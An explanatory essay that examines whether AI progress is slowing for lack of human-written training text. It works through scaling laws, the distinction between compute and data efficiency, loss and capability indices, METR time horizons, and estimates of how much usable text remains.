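# Is AI progress slowing for lack of training data, and do algorithmic efficiency gains make up for it?

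## What is the claim, and what would count as an offset?

A large language model is a program trained to predict text, using a very large collection of writing, much of it from the public web. It can then answer questions, write software and work through mathematics. From about 2020 developers improved these models largely by scaling, which means increasing the model's size, the amount of text and the amount of computation together. Developers can keep adding chips and data centres as long as somebody pays for them, but the supply of human writing grows slowly. Since about 2024 a number of researchers and executives have argued that developers have used most of the text they can get, and that progress is therefore slowing or soon will. Others reply that better methods let a model learn more from the same text and computation, so the shortage matters less than it seems.

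### The claim as its holders state it

The best-known version of the claim comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI. At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024, he said that the field had reached "peak data" and that pretraining as researchers then practised it would end. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a large body of text.) He argued that computation keeps growing because chips, algorithms and computing clusters all improve, while data does not grow because there is only one internet. He compared data to a fossil fuel. He suggested several things that might come next, including synthetic data (training text that models write themselves) and using more computation when a model answers, and he did not conclude that progress would stop.

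Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, put it more strongly in January 2025. "We've exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge", he said of AI training in a livestream that TRT World reported, adding that this had happened in 2024. He said the only way to supplement that knowledge was with synthetic data, where a model writes an essay or proposes a thesis, grades its own work and learns from the result. He warned that models sometimes produce false statements that look true, and that self-grading may not distinguish these from true ones. Andrew Duncan of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, said Musk's statement agreed with an academic estimate that public data could run out by 2026.

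Musk's sentence conflates collecting text with learning from it. Developers may well have collected nearly all the text within their reach, but that doesn't mean their models have learned everything in it, just as a person who reads every book in a library once won't have learned everything in them. A good deal of human knowledge is also missing from that text because nobody wrote it down or its owners never published it.

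The newest and most deliberate statement of the claim comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that recruits a panel of researchers every five years to answer the same set of questions about AI. Its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. The panel had twelve members and was led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, according to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026). *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's twelve takeaways in full. The first is that scaling led to the main advances of the past five years but "is running into data and compute constraints". In Constantin's summary, developers are running short of new, high-quality data, compute for the leading models costs too much, and the panel expects the next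 phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

The panel lists a shortage of data together with a shortage of affordable compute, so even a clear slowdown would not show on its own which shortage caused it. The panel also does not report a slowdown. In the last takeaway on Smith's list, it calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and says that the next five should surprise us as much if that pace holds, but it does not say whether it will.

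According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the group admits that its 2021 report did not foresee ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) announces a seminar by Wooldridge on the new report, which takes up why insiders underestimated how far scaling would go. The earlier panel expected too little from scaling, but that doesn't prove this one does too. Still, "running out of road" is an informed judgement, which is weaker evidence than a measurement.

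Each of these people says that one method of improving AI is becoming less effective and points to another, and none says that progress will end. They disagree with the optimists mostly about how much less the old method will contribute and how much the new ones will add. To frame the question this way, we first need to know what text does for a model.

### Loss, training compute and the scaling law

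A token is a piece of text that a language model reads as one unit, on average about 0.8 of an English word. In pretraining, the model processes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Loss* measures how badly it predicts. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over a body of text. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss on it is 0.69; at one in ten, the loss is 2.3. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned, in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

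*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. For pretraining there is a good approximation:

C = 6ND

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A developer with a fixed compute budget can therefore train a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller one on more.

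Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out which is better in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The first term, E, is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. Text is partly unpredictable. For example, no amount of training text would let a model reliably predict which name follows "my neighbour is called". The second term is the penalty for limited model size. A small model has too few parameters to represent all the regularities in its text, and the penalty shrinks as N grows. The third is the penalty for limited text. A model that has seen a pattern only twice estimates it poorly, however many parameters it has, so this penalty shrinks only as D grows. The remaining letters are constants estimated by the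 fit. Both exponents are small, around 0.3, so each further reduction in a penalty takes a much larger increase in model size or text than the last one did.

The loss is the sum of the three terms, and a larger model reduces only the second. If a shortage of text keeps D from growing, the loss can approach E + B/D^β but never fall below it, however large the model is.

In an invented example, a developer's model has an E of 1.80, the size penalty and the text penalty each start at 0.10, and both exponents are one third. The loss is then 2.00. The developer now increases training compute. In one case she has no new text, so all the added compute goes into a larger model. In the other, she has as much new text as she can use.

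| Training compute | Loss, no new text | Loss, text grows with the model |
|---|---|---|
| as today | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 8 times | 1.950 | 1.941 |
| 64 times | 1.925 | 1.900 |
| 1,000 times | 1.910 | 1.863 |
| without limit | 1.900 | 1.800 |

At first the shortage makes little difference. With eight times the compute, the two developers' losses are within a hundredth of each other. By 64 times, the developer with enough text has reached a loss that the other can't reach with any amount of compute. So on this formula, a data shortage appears as a gradual decline in how much additional compute improves a model, rather than a sudden stop in a particular year. That makes it harder to notice and easier to confuse with other problems.

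The right-hand column assumes *compute-optimal training*, which means dividing compute between model size N and training text D to minimise the loss L for a fixed budget C = 6ND. At this optimum, a one per cent increase in N reduces the loss by as much as a one per cent increase in D. The best D grows in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). When the exponents are equal, this is the square root of C, so a hundred times the compute calls for about ten times the text.

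Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, used roughly the same compute but had four times as many parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly all the tests they ran. Gopher was undertrained, meaning it had too few tokens for its size. Many developers now overtrain their models, using more tokens per parameter than the optimum. This uses up text faster, but smaller models are cheaper to serve to customers.

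Under the square-root rule, a long rise in compute also requires more text. Infobae reports the Stanford panel's estimate that a leading model cost about $5 million in 2021 and close to $500 million in 2026. If the price of compute had stayed the same and all the money had gone to compute-optimal pretraining, this hundredfold rise in spending would have required ten times the text. Chips became cheaper per operation in those years, so the real multiple would be higher.

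The formula is a fit to experiments, and no theory guarantees that it holds at sizes nobody has tried. It assumes that the model is trained on each token only once. It predicts loss on ordinary text, and a given fall in loss may bring a large gain on one task and none on another. Most importantly, its constants depend on the training method and the kind of text, so the floor applies to larger models only if they are trained the same way. A method that lets a model learn more from each token has a lower floor.

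### Saving compute and saving text

The resources needed to train a model of a given ability fall by a large factor every year, and people who say that algorithms will make up for the data shortage often have this in mind. Whether it offsets the shortage depends on how much of the saving is in data rather than compute.

*Compute efficiency* is the capability a developer gets per unit of training compute. A "mixture of experts", for example, divides a model into many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. This reduces the arithmetic per token and saves the developer money, but the model still trains on just as many tokens. In the table above, a method that reduces the compute per training step has the same effect as a bigger budget. It moves the developer with no new text further down her column, towards the same 1.900.

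*Data efficiency* is the capability that a developer gets per token of distinct training data. Suppose she trains a model on the same collection four times, with measures to keep it from merely memorising the text, and it learns more than it would have from one pass. Data efficiency has gone up, but training has used about four times the compute, so compute efficiency may well have gone down. If a new method let the model learn as much from one token as it did from eight under the old method, the text penalty in the example would halve, and the floor would fall from 1.900 to 1.850.

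Some methods save both compute and text. The optimizer, for example, is the rule for adjusting the model's parameters after each batch. An optimizer that reaches the same loss in half as many steps saves half the compute, and it also saves half the text if every step reads fresh text. But an improvement that halves the compute needed for some level of performance could have saved half the text or none. This matters because most published rates of software progress measure compute.

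Greater compute efficiency can even worsen the data shortage. If a developer's methods become four times as compute-efficient and her budget stays the same, it is as if she had four times the compute. By the square-root rule, she can now use twice as much text, so she runs out of it sooner.

The same distinction applies to the Stanford panel's forecast, where smarter algorithms could mean either kind of efficiency. Smaller models alone don't reduce the need for text. Under the scaling law, a smaller model has a larger size penalty, so it needs more tokens to reach the same loss unless something else makes up the difference, such as training on a larger model's output. Giving a model more time to reason uses compute when it answers a question rather than during pretraining. The scaling law has no term for this, so gains from reasoning can come even if pretraining loss has reached a floor.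 Only evidence about capability can show how large those gains are.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

D is the number of training tokens, with every token counted the same. People who complain of a data shortage usually mean a shortage of a particular kind of data, and they differ on which kind.

A developer increases data *quantity* by getting more of a kind of data it already has, such as another ten million news articles on top of an existing ten million. The limit Sutskever describes, that there is only one internet, is a limit on quantity.

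Data *quality* means having better examples of the same skills. A page of worked problems with correct steps teaches algebra better than a forum thread in which people guess at the answer and half of them are wrong. A developer can improve quality by removing the bad pages, which leaves fewer tokens but may produce a better model, so a token count alone is an unreliable measure of the data shortage.

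Data *coverage* is the range of skills that the training data represents. For example, almost nobody publishes a full record of how an engineer spent two weeks tracing a fault in a power station, including the failed attempts. The web has the manual and perhaps the final report. Adding ten million news articles or cleaner copies of the manual would not supply the missing record. This gap barely affects a model's average loss on web text, which seldom requires the missing skill, but it shows when someone asks the model to find the fault.

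Each kind of shortage has a different remedy. Methods that get more from each token help with quantity, while filtering and rewriting help with quality. For coverage, somebody has to produce the missing material or build a setting where a model can practise the skill and be scored. A better algorithm may infer a little of what the text leaves out, but not the rest. The phrase "new, high-quality data" in Constantin's account of the panel's view combines at least two of these shortages. Musk's "sum of human knowledge" sounds like a claim about coverage, although the evidence people usually offer for it concerns quantity.

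### Two meanings of "offset"

The claim that efficiency gains offset the shortage of text can mean either that progress continues at some pace or that it continues at its former pace. The first claim is weak, because refuting it would require showing that models had stopped improving altogether. The second is strong, and it is the one that matters to anyone who has projected the trend of the past five years onto the next five.

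A little notation keeps them apart. Before the shortage, let scaling contribute an amount *s* to each year's progress and better methods an amount *m*, on whatever measure of capability one trusts. The former pace was *s* + *m*. The shortage then lowers the contribution of scaling to *s′*, and methods contribute *m′*. Progress continues if

s′ + m′ > 0

and it keeps its former pace only if

m′ − m ≥ s − s′

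For an offset, the contribution of better methods has to *rise* by at least as much as the contribution of scaling has fallen. If methods improve next year exactly as fast as they did last year, then *m′* equals *m* and they offset none of the loss. Progress slows by the full amount of the loss, even though the efficiency gains may be large.

The pace of AI progress in the early 2020s already included every improvement in architecture, optimizers and text selection that researchers made in those years, so those improvements can't be counted again as compensation for a data shortage. Keeping up that pace with less new data would take faster algorithmic improvement or another source of progress. The argument that "algorithms improve severalfold a year, so the data shortage does not matter" therefore supports the weak meaning well, but it supports the strong one only if the rate of improvement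 is increasing.

How hard this condition is to meet depends on how much of the former pace came from *s* and how much from *m*. According to Infobae, the Stanford panel holds that more data and more compute explain nearly all of the progress of these five years. If so, *m* was small, and methods would have to contribute more than they ever have. If methods already contributed a large share, they would have less to make up. The split has to be measured, and estimates of the rate of software progress vary widely.

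*m* may also fall when *s* does. Some of the gains that researchers credit to better methods came from better text, and a shortage of good text could slow those gains too. Some efficiency gains are also larger at larger scale, so a developer who stops scaling would forgo the larger gains. Both effects would make *m′* smaller than *m*, and methods would have to make up for that slowdown before they could offset any of the fall in *s*.

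By contrast, a source of progress that was absent from the former pace counts in full as an offset. Training models through practice on automatically scored tasks, and having them reason at length before they answer, contributed little to the leading models before late 2024. The gains from these methods are therefore additional to the pace of 2020 to 2023 but already included in the pace of 2025. Anyone who says that progress has kept its former pace has to specify which years they are using for comparison.

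## Has AI progress slowed?

When people say that AI progress has slowed, some mean that larger pretraining runs now bring smaller gains, and others mean that models are improving more slowly, whatever the method. The first can be true without the second, because a developer whose larger runs disappoint may improve its models in other ways. Writers often treat the two claims as one. For example, *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* (Sparks, 2024), a November 2024 overview on the website of Georgetown's law school, cited reports that larger datasets were losing their effect and concluded that AI's explosive growth might be ending.

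### Orion and GPT-4.5

Those reports mostly concerned Orion, the model that OpenAI was preparing as the successor to GPT-4. According to Digital Trends' *Is AI already plateauing?*, unnamed OpenAI employees told The Information, a technology news site, that Orion's improvement over GPT-4 was "far smaller" than GPT-4's over GPT-3, and that it was not reliably better at some tasks, such as coding. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* reported that it did improve at language. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024) relayed that OpenAI had set up a team to work out how to keep improving its models as new training data ran short.

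These articles are all based on one report, so they count as one piece of evidence. Accounts of disappointing models at Google and Anthropic appeared in the same month. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the problem as common to the major developers.

The staff in that article said that Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training and then finished only modestly ahead of it. The scaling law predicts something like this. With an exponent of one third, quadrupling the tokens multiplies the text penalty by 4^(−1/3), or 0.63. The last three quarters of the run therefore remove only a little over a third of the text penalty that remained, and they don't reduce the penalty for limited model size. To show that scaling had gone wrong, one would need to know that Orion's final loss was higher than the law predicted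 for a model of that size trained on that much text.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Fortune (2025) found no clear leap across the board, and two former employees told the magazine that OpenAI had originally intended Orion to be GPT-5. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called GPT-4.5 "a nothing burger". The model came from a larger pretraining run, but it could not work through a problem in steps before it answered. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same week, could, and this method did better on many tests.

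### OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives better evidence about pretraining. It reports the loss (which it calls log-perplexity) of OpenAI's base models, meaning the models after pretraining and before any further training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then to about 45.

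Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI measured all 13 models on the same text, which it took from its own codebase and kept out of training. Two straight lines fit the points well. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. From February 2026 on, it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

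At 0.022 a year, the loss falls by less than 0.09 over those four years. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in the first year was about 0.08, which leaves almost nothing for the next three. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also sees little difference on the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining.

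So pretraining at OpenAI does seem to have stalled for a time, but that doesn't show that larger runs had stopped producing better models. Mowshowitz makes an exception for GPT-4.5, a larger model whose loss he puts close to that of the much later GPT-5.5. If he is right, GPT-4.5 was the best text predictor OpenAI had built until then, though it was widely considered a disappointment in 2025. Loss may have stayed flat in the models before and after it partly because OpenAI did not keep building models of that size. By outside estimates, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

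The stall also ended. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the series as confirmation from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining still works. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the steep fall of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automated research. That fall would be hard to explain if a hard limit on text had already applied in 2024, unless OpenAI had found a way around it.

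The shape of the curve may be misleading. The test text is code, and a model can get better at predicting code without improving at prose or anything else. The set is also small, as OpenAI admits. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one makes fewer and longer tokens, each is harder to predict, and the loss per token goes up even for an equally good model. Without a correction, this would make the flat stretch look flatter than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, although Mowshowitz doubts it.

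Anthropic has since published its own curve, which also shows loss falling over time (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Mint's *Explained* reports a similar point from Pachocki, that reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable but leaves its loss unchanged. Assessing the wider claim about progress therefore requires testing finished models.

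### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Finished models are hard to compare over several years, because a test that GPT-3.5 could attempt is now too easy to separate the leading models. The research institute Epoch AI deals with this by combining nearly 40 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI. The statistics resemble those that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. For a closely related index of mathematical ability, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) writes out the formula:

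p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. With a = 1, a model whose ability is two units above the question's difficulty answers correctly 88 per cent of the time, and one four units above does so 98 per cent of the time. A program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. A model is rated as high-ability if it does well on hard questions, and a question is rated as hard if able models do badly on it. Two models can therefore be compared even if nobody gave them the same test.

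The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model at 165 is not "10 per cent more capable" than GPT-5. Differences between scores are what carry meaning. These are some of them:

| Model | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 |
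| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year from then to the end of 2025. The last row comes from a later entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. From Gemini 3 Pro to GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose 12 points in about ten months, or close to 15 points a year. This rate is rough because the two scores come from different editions of the index. On this measure, the pace nearly doubled in 2024 and has held since.

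The significance of the doubling depends on the earlier years it is compared with. GPT-4 held the top score for almost a year, and GPT-4 Turbo, released 13 months after GPT-4, scored only 1.5 points higher. Epoch AI also warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are highly uncertain. That uncertainty is a fair reason to doubt the size of the acceleration, but the table gives much less support for a slowdown.

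The index also provides a measurement that the Orion stories lacked. The original GPT-4 scored about 21 points above InstructGPT, a model of GPT-3's size that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, which scored 104.6. GPT-4.5 scored 11 points above GPT-4, so the unnamed employees' description of the second gain as "far smaller" looks about right. But the 95 per cent range for GPT-4 alone runs from 115 to 133, and all three models differ in training method as well as size. GPT-4.5 also scored 7 points above the version of GPT-4o from three months earlier. That would have looked like a good result, but o1, a model that reasons before it answers, had already scored 142.

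In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for an acceleration more formally by fitting eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the earlier data for each of four measures and checking how well each curve predicted the later data. For three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and the index of mathematics), the best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure was WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. A single straight line fitted the WeirdML data best, showing neither acceleration nor slowdown. However, only about a year of that data came from before the reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

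### Time horizons

METR measures AI models' ability in human working time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes its original method. The researchers combined tasks from three collections, ranging from ones that take a software developer a few seconds to research problems on which most experts make progress given eight hours. They rated each task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs for it, then had a model attempt the tasks and fitted a curve to its chance of success against the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50 per cent. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that METR also takes a stricter figure, for 80 per cent success, from the same curve.

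The tasks used to measure time horizons are mostly software engineering, with a clear test of success, so a horizon of five hours does not mean that a model can do half of everything a person does in five hours. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, about the same as older models.

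The trend is still steep. According to Globaia, the time horizon METR measures rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026. It doubled about 15 times in those seven years, or once every six months or so. Recent doublings came faster. The best model at the end of 2024, o1, had a horizon of 41 minutes, according to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025). Over the next 16 months, the horizon doubled about four and a half times to reach 17 hours, or once every three and a half months or so. METR changed its set of tasks along the way, so the comparison is approximate.

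The method no longer works for the strongest models, because they fail too few tasks for METR to estimate the task length at which they would fail half the time. In January 2026 METR more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer, but only to 31. When a model completes most of these, this length lies near or beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on a few failures and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR now flags any estimate above 16 hours as less reliable. The measure therefore can't show whether progress among the best models has slowed or accelerated further since the spring of 2026.

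### METR's review of Anthropic

The main source for the most recent months is a review METR carried out inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI and estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that most of the acceleration came from Anthropic's researchers using AI in their work.

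In the review, METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But METR said that it had no confidence in this conclusion and that its view of these obstacles had changed several times during the work. Readers can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

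The factor of two probably does not apply to the whole field. The estimate drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article from the small news site Bot Mutiny. The factor of two also draws on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's finding but grants that the public models alone could show a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. METR raises the possibility that progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. These doubts concern the size of the acceleration. The lowest figure that METR got from any variant of its analysis was 1.1, which is still not a slowdown.

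### The sceptics

Developers train their models on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, so scores can rise faster than usefulness. Epoch AI concedes that much of this applies to its own result. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and where developers have concentrated their training. Progress did not accelerate on WeirdML, which has unusual rules that developers have not trained for. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) also reports that models struggle to learn from repeated attempts at a test Epoch AI's researchers built around a complex board game.

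In September 2026 Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI will not improve itself at a runaway rate. According to the summary in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks show AI automating only short pieces of the work, and Naam saw no sign that progress was accelerating. By the time Naam published a later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, OpenAI had released figures up to October. The length of task that its systems completed 80 per cent of the time had grown since June, but much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

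This is a serious objection to reading METR's chart as a forecast of what AI will do in an office. It is weak evidence of a slowdown, and Naam does not offer it as that; he expects progress that is very fast by the standards of almost any other technology. Four months of data from one company are too few to establish a trend, and there is no matching series from 2023 or 2024 to compare the growth with. The figures show a large gap between tidy tasks and messy ones, but not whether that gap used to be smaller.

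*AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026) leads with a financial argument. Ed Zitron, a writer on the technology industry, estimates that the data centres companies have planned will cost $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion, though the prices per gigawatt he cites imply $15 trillion to $19 trillion. He doubts that lenders can supply that much, and estimates that AI would need at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to survive. If he is right, developers will have to stop scaling for lack of funds, and future models will improve more slowly. The cause would be a shortage of capital rather than text, and the argument is not evidence of whether the models of mid-2026 were improving more slowly than those of 2024.

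Many people felt that AI had stalled in 2025 because, as Transformer observed at the end of that year, models were already good enough for the questions most people ask, and the advances were most noticeable in coding tools, which most people never use.

### Pace and price

According to Noahpinion's summary, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has cost more in research spending than the last. Falling returns like this are compatible with everything in the ECI table, and they are probably what many people in the industry mean when they say that scaling is running out.

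On the evidence up to early December 2026, AI progress has not generally slowed in mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can score. Progress there sped up in 2024 and has since either held its pace or sped up again. Work that is hard to score has been measured too little to tell. The case for a slowdown is stronger for pretraining alone. OpenAI's loss figures support a stall from 2023 to early 2026, although they cover only one company and one kind of text, and the loss has fallen quickly since. OpenAI was worried about its supply of new text during the stall, so a data shortage is a plausible cause. But a decision to build smaller, cheaper models would have produced a similar stall.

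## How much human-written text is left to train on?

According to the reports about Orion, OpenAI was running short of new text in 2024. This is weak evidence of how much text exists, because one developer's collection may be far smaller than the total people have written. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated that total and projected that developers would use up the high-quality part by 2024. Its June 2024 update moved the date to about 2028, and most people who quote a figure for the remaining text now take it from the update.

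### Counting the stock

The 2024 count starts from Google's index, the set of web pages that its search engine can return. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the index's size from word frequencies. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it, then the index holds about 250 billion pages. They did this with 100 words and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95 per cent range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about four bytes, so 250 billion pages hold about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that varies every input over its range gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

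Much of this text is useless for training. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers can use between 10 and 40 per cent of web text once they have removed the duplicates. They based this range on how much web text other researchers had discarded to get the best models. One team did best by keeping a tenth of the original crawl, while another's filters removed only about 30 per cent.

The last adjustment is for repetition, since a model still learns something from text it has already seen. Experiments suggest that repeating a collection can make it worth at most 3 to 15 times its size in fresh text. Reaching 15 would take far more passes than developers normally make, so Villalobos and colleagues capped the multiplier at 5.

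A fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is usable, which leaves about 100 trillion. Repeating that text during training can teach a model as much as 300 to 500 trillion tokens of fresh text would. The summary that accompanied the paper *Will we run out of data?* (2024) puts this *effective stock* at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. People often mistake the 300 trillion for the amount of actual text, which is perhaps a third of that.

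Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024), a blog post from the month before, counted the text source by source:

| Source | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|
| Good web text, all languages | 60–160 |
| Every distinct book | 21 |
| Posts on Twitter/X | 11 |
| Speech on YouTube, transcribed | 7 |
| US federal court documents | 2.7 |
| Academic articles | 1 |
| Public code | 0.8 |
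| Private code | 20 |
| Stored instant messages | 650 |
| Stored email | 1,200 |

The post puts the upper limit for usable public text at 100 to 200 trillion tokens, which agrees well with the 100 trillion above. This agreement is weak evidence, since the author describes the reasoning behind the web figure as "extremely crude". The table does reliably show that the most prized sources are small. For example, all the academic articles ever published come to about 1 trillion tokens.

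A third check gives a lower figure. FineWeb, a widely used collection of filtered English pages from the public web archive Common Crawl, has 15 trillion tokens. Educating Silicon reports that removing every duplicate would leave only 3 to 4 trillion. That is about 6 per cent of the English text in the archive, less than the 10 per cent that Villalobos and colleagues took as their minimum. Six per cent of the whole index would be 30 trillion distinct tokens, equivalent to 90 to 150 trillion with repetition. Removing every duplicate may be too strict, because FineWeb's makers found that it made models perform worse. But the result suggests that the lower end of the published interval should be taken seriously.

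Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate since. A Silicon Canals article that cites research from 2025 still uses the June 2024 figure.

### The forecast and its record

Villalobos and colleagues projected the demand for text in two ways. First, they extended the historical trend. The datasets of notable language models had grown about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest would have 58 trillion tokens in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and, in 2028, 332 trillion, more than the effective stock. Second, they projected training compute and calculated the compute-optimal amount of text for it. This method gives much the same path until about 2030, then slower growth as power, chips and money begin to limit compute. Giving both methods equal weight, they estimated with 80 per cent confidence that the stock would be fully used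 between 2026 and 2032.

The earlier version of this forecast failed because it underestimated the stock of good training data. In 2022 the group assumed that this data was a roughly even mix of web pages and curated collections such as books and scientific papers, which gave a stock of about 10 trillion tokens. Researchers then showed that carefully filtered web text could train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Others showed that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised it by a further factor of two to five.

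The 2022 forecast was about right about how much text models would need. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, more than the forecast's estimate of the entire stock. The forecast misjudged which text counts as usable, and the 2024 version depends on a similar judgement. Better filtering or better ways of repeating text could again push the date when text runs out later, while a stricter view of duplicates would make it earlier.

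We can already compare the 2024 forecast with what developers have done. Epoch AI, where Villalobos and colleagues made the forecast, keeps a table of dataset sizes that runs to August 2025. We can supplement it with developers' own reports, including *Kimi K2* (2025), *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026).

| Model | Date | Training tokens (trillions) |
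|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 |
| Trinity Large | February 2026 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 |

From Llama 3 to Qwen3, the largest dataset in the table grew 2.4-fold in a year, as forecast. Growth then stopped, and none of the 2026 models in the table comes close to the 58 trillion tokens that the trend implies for that year.

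These developers may already be short of good text, or they may have had no reason to buy enough compute to use more. DeepSeek's report slightly favours the second explanation. DeepSeek trained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens from a corpus of more than 32 trillion, so the model went through the text about once. A developer short of text would probably have repeated more of it, although a corpus can contain hidden repeats, as FineWeb does.

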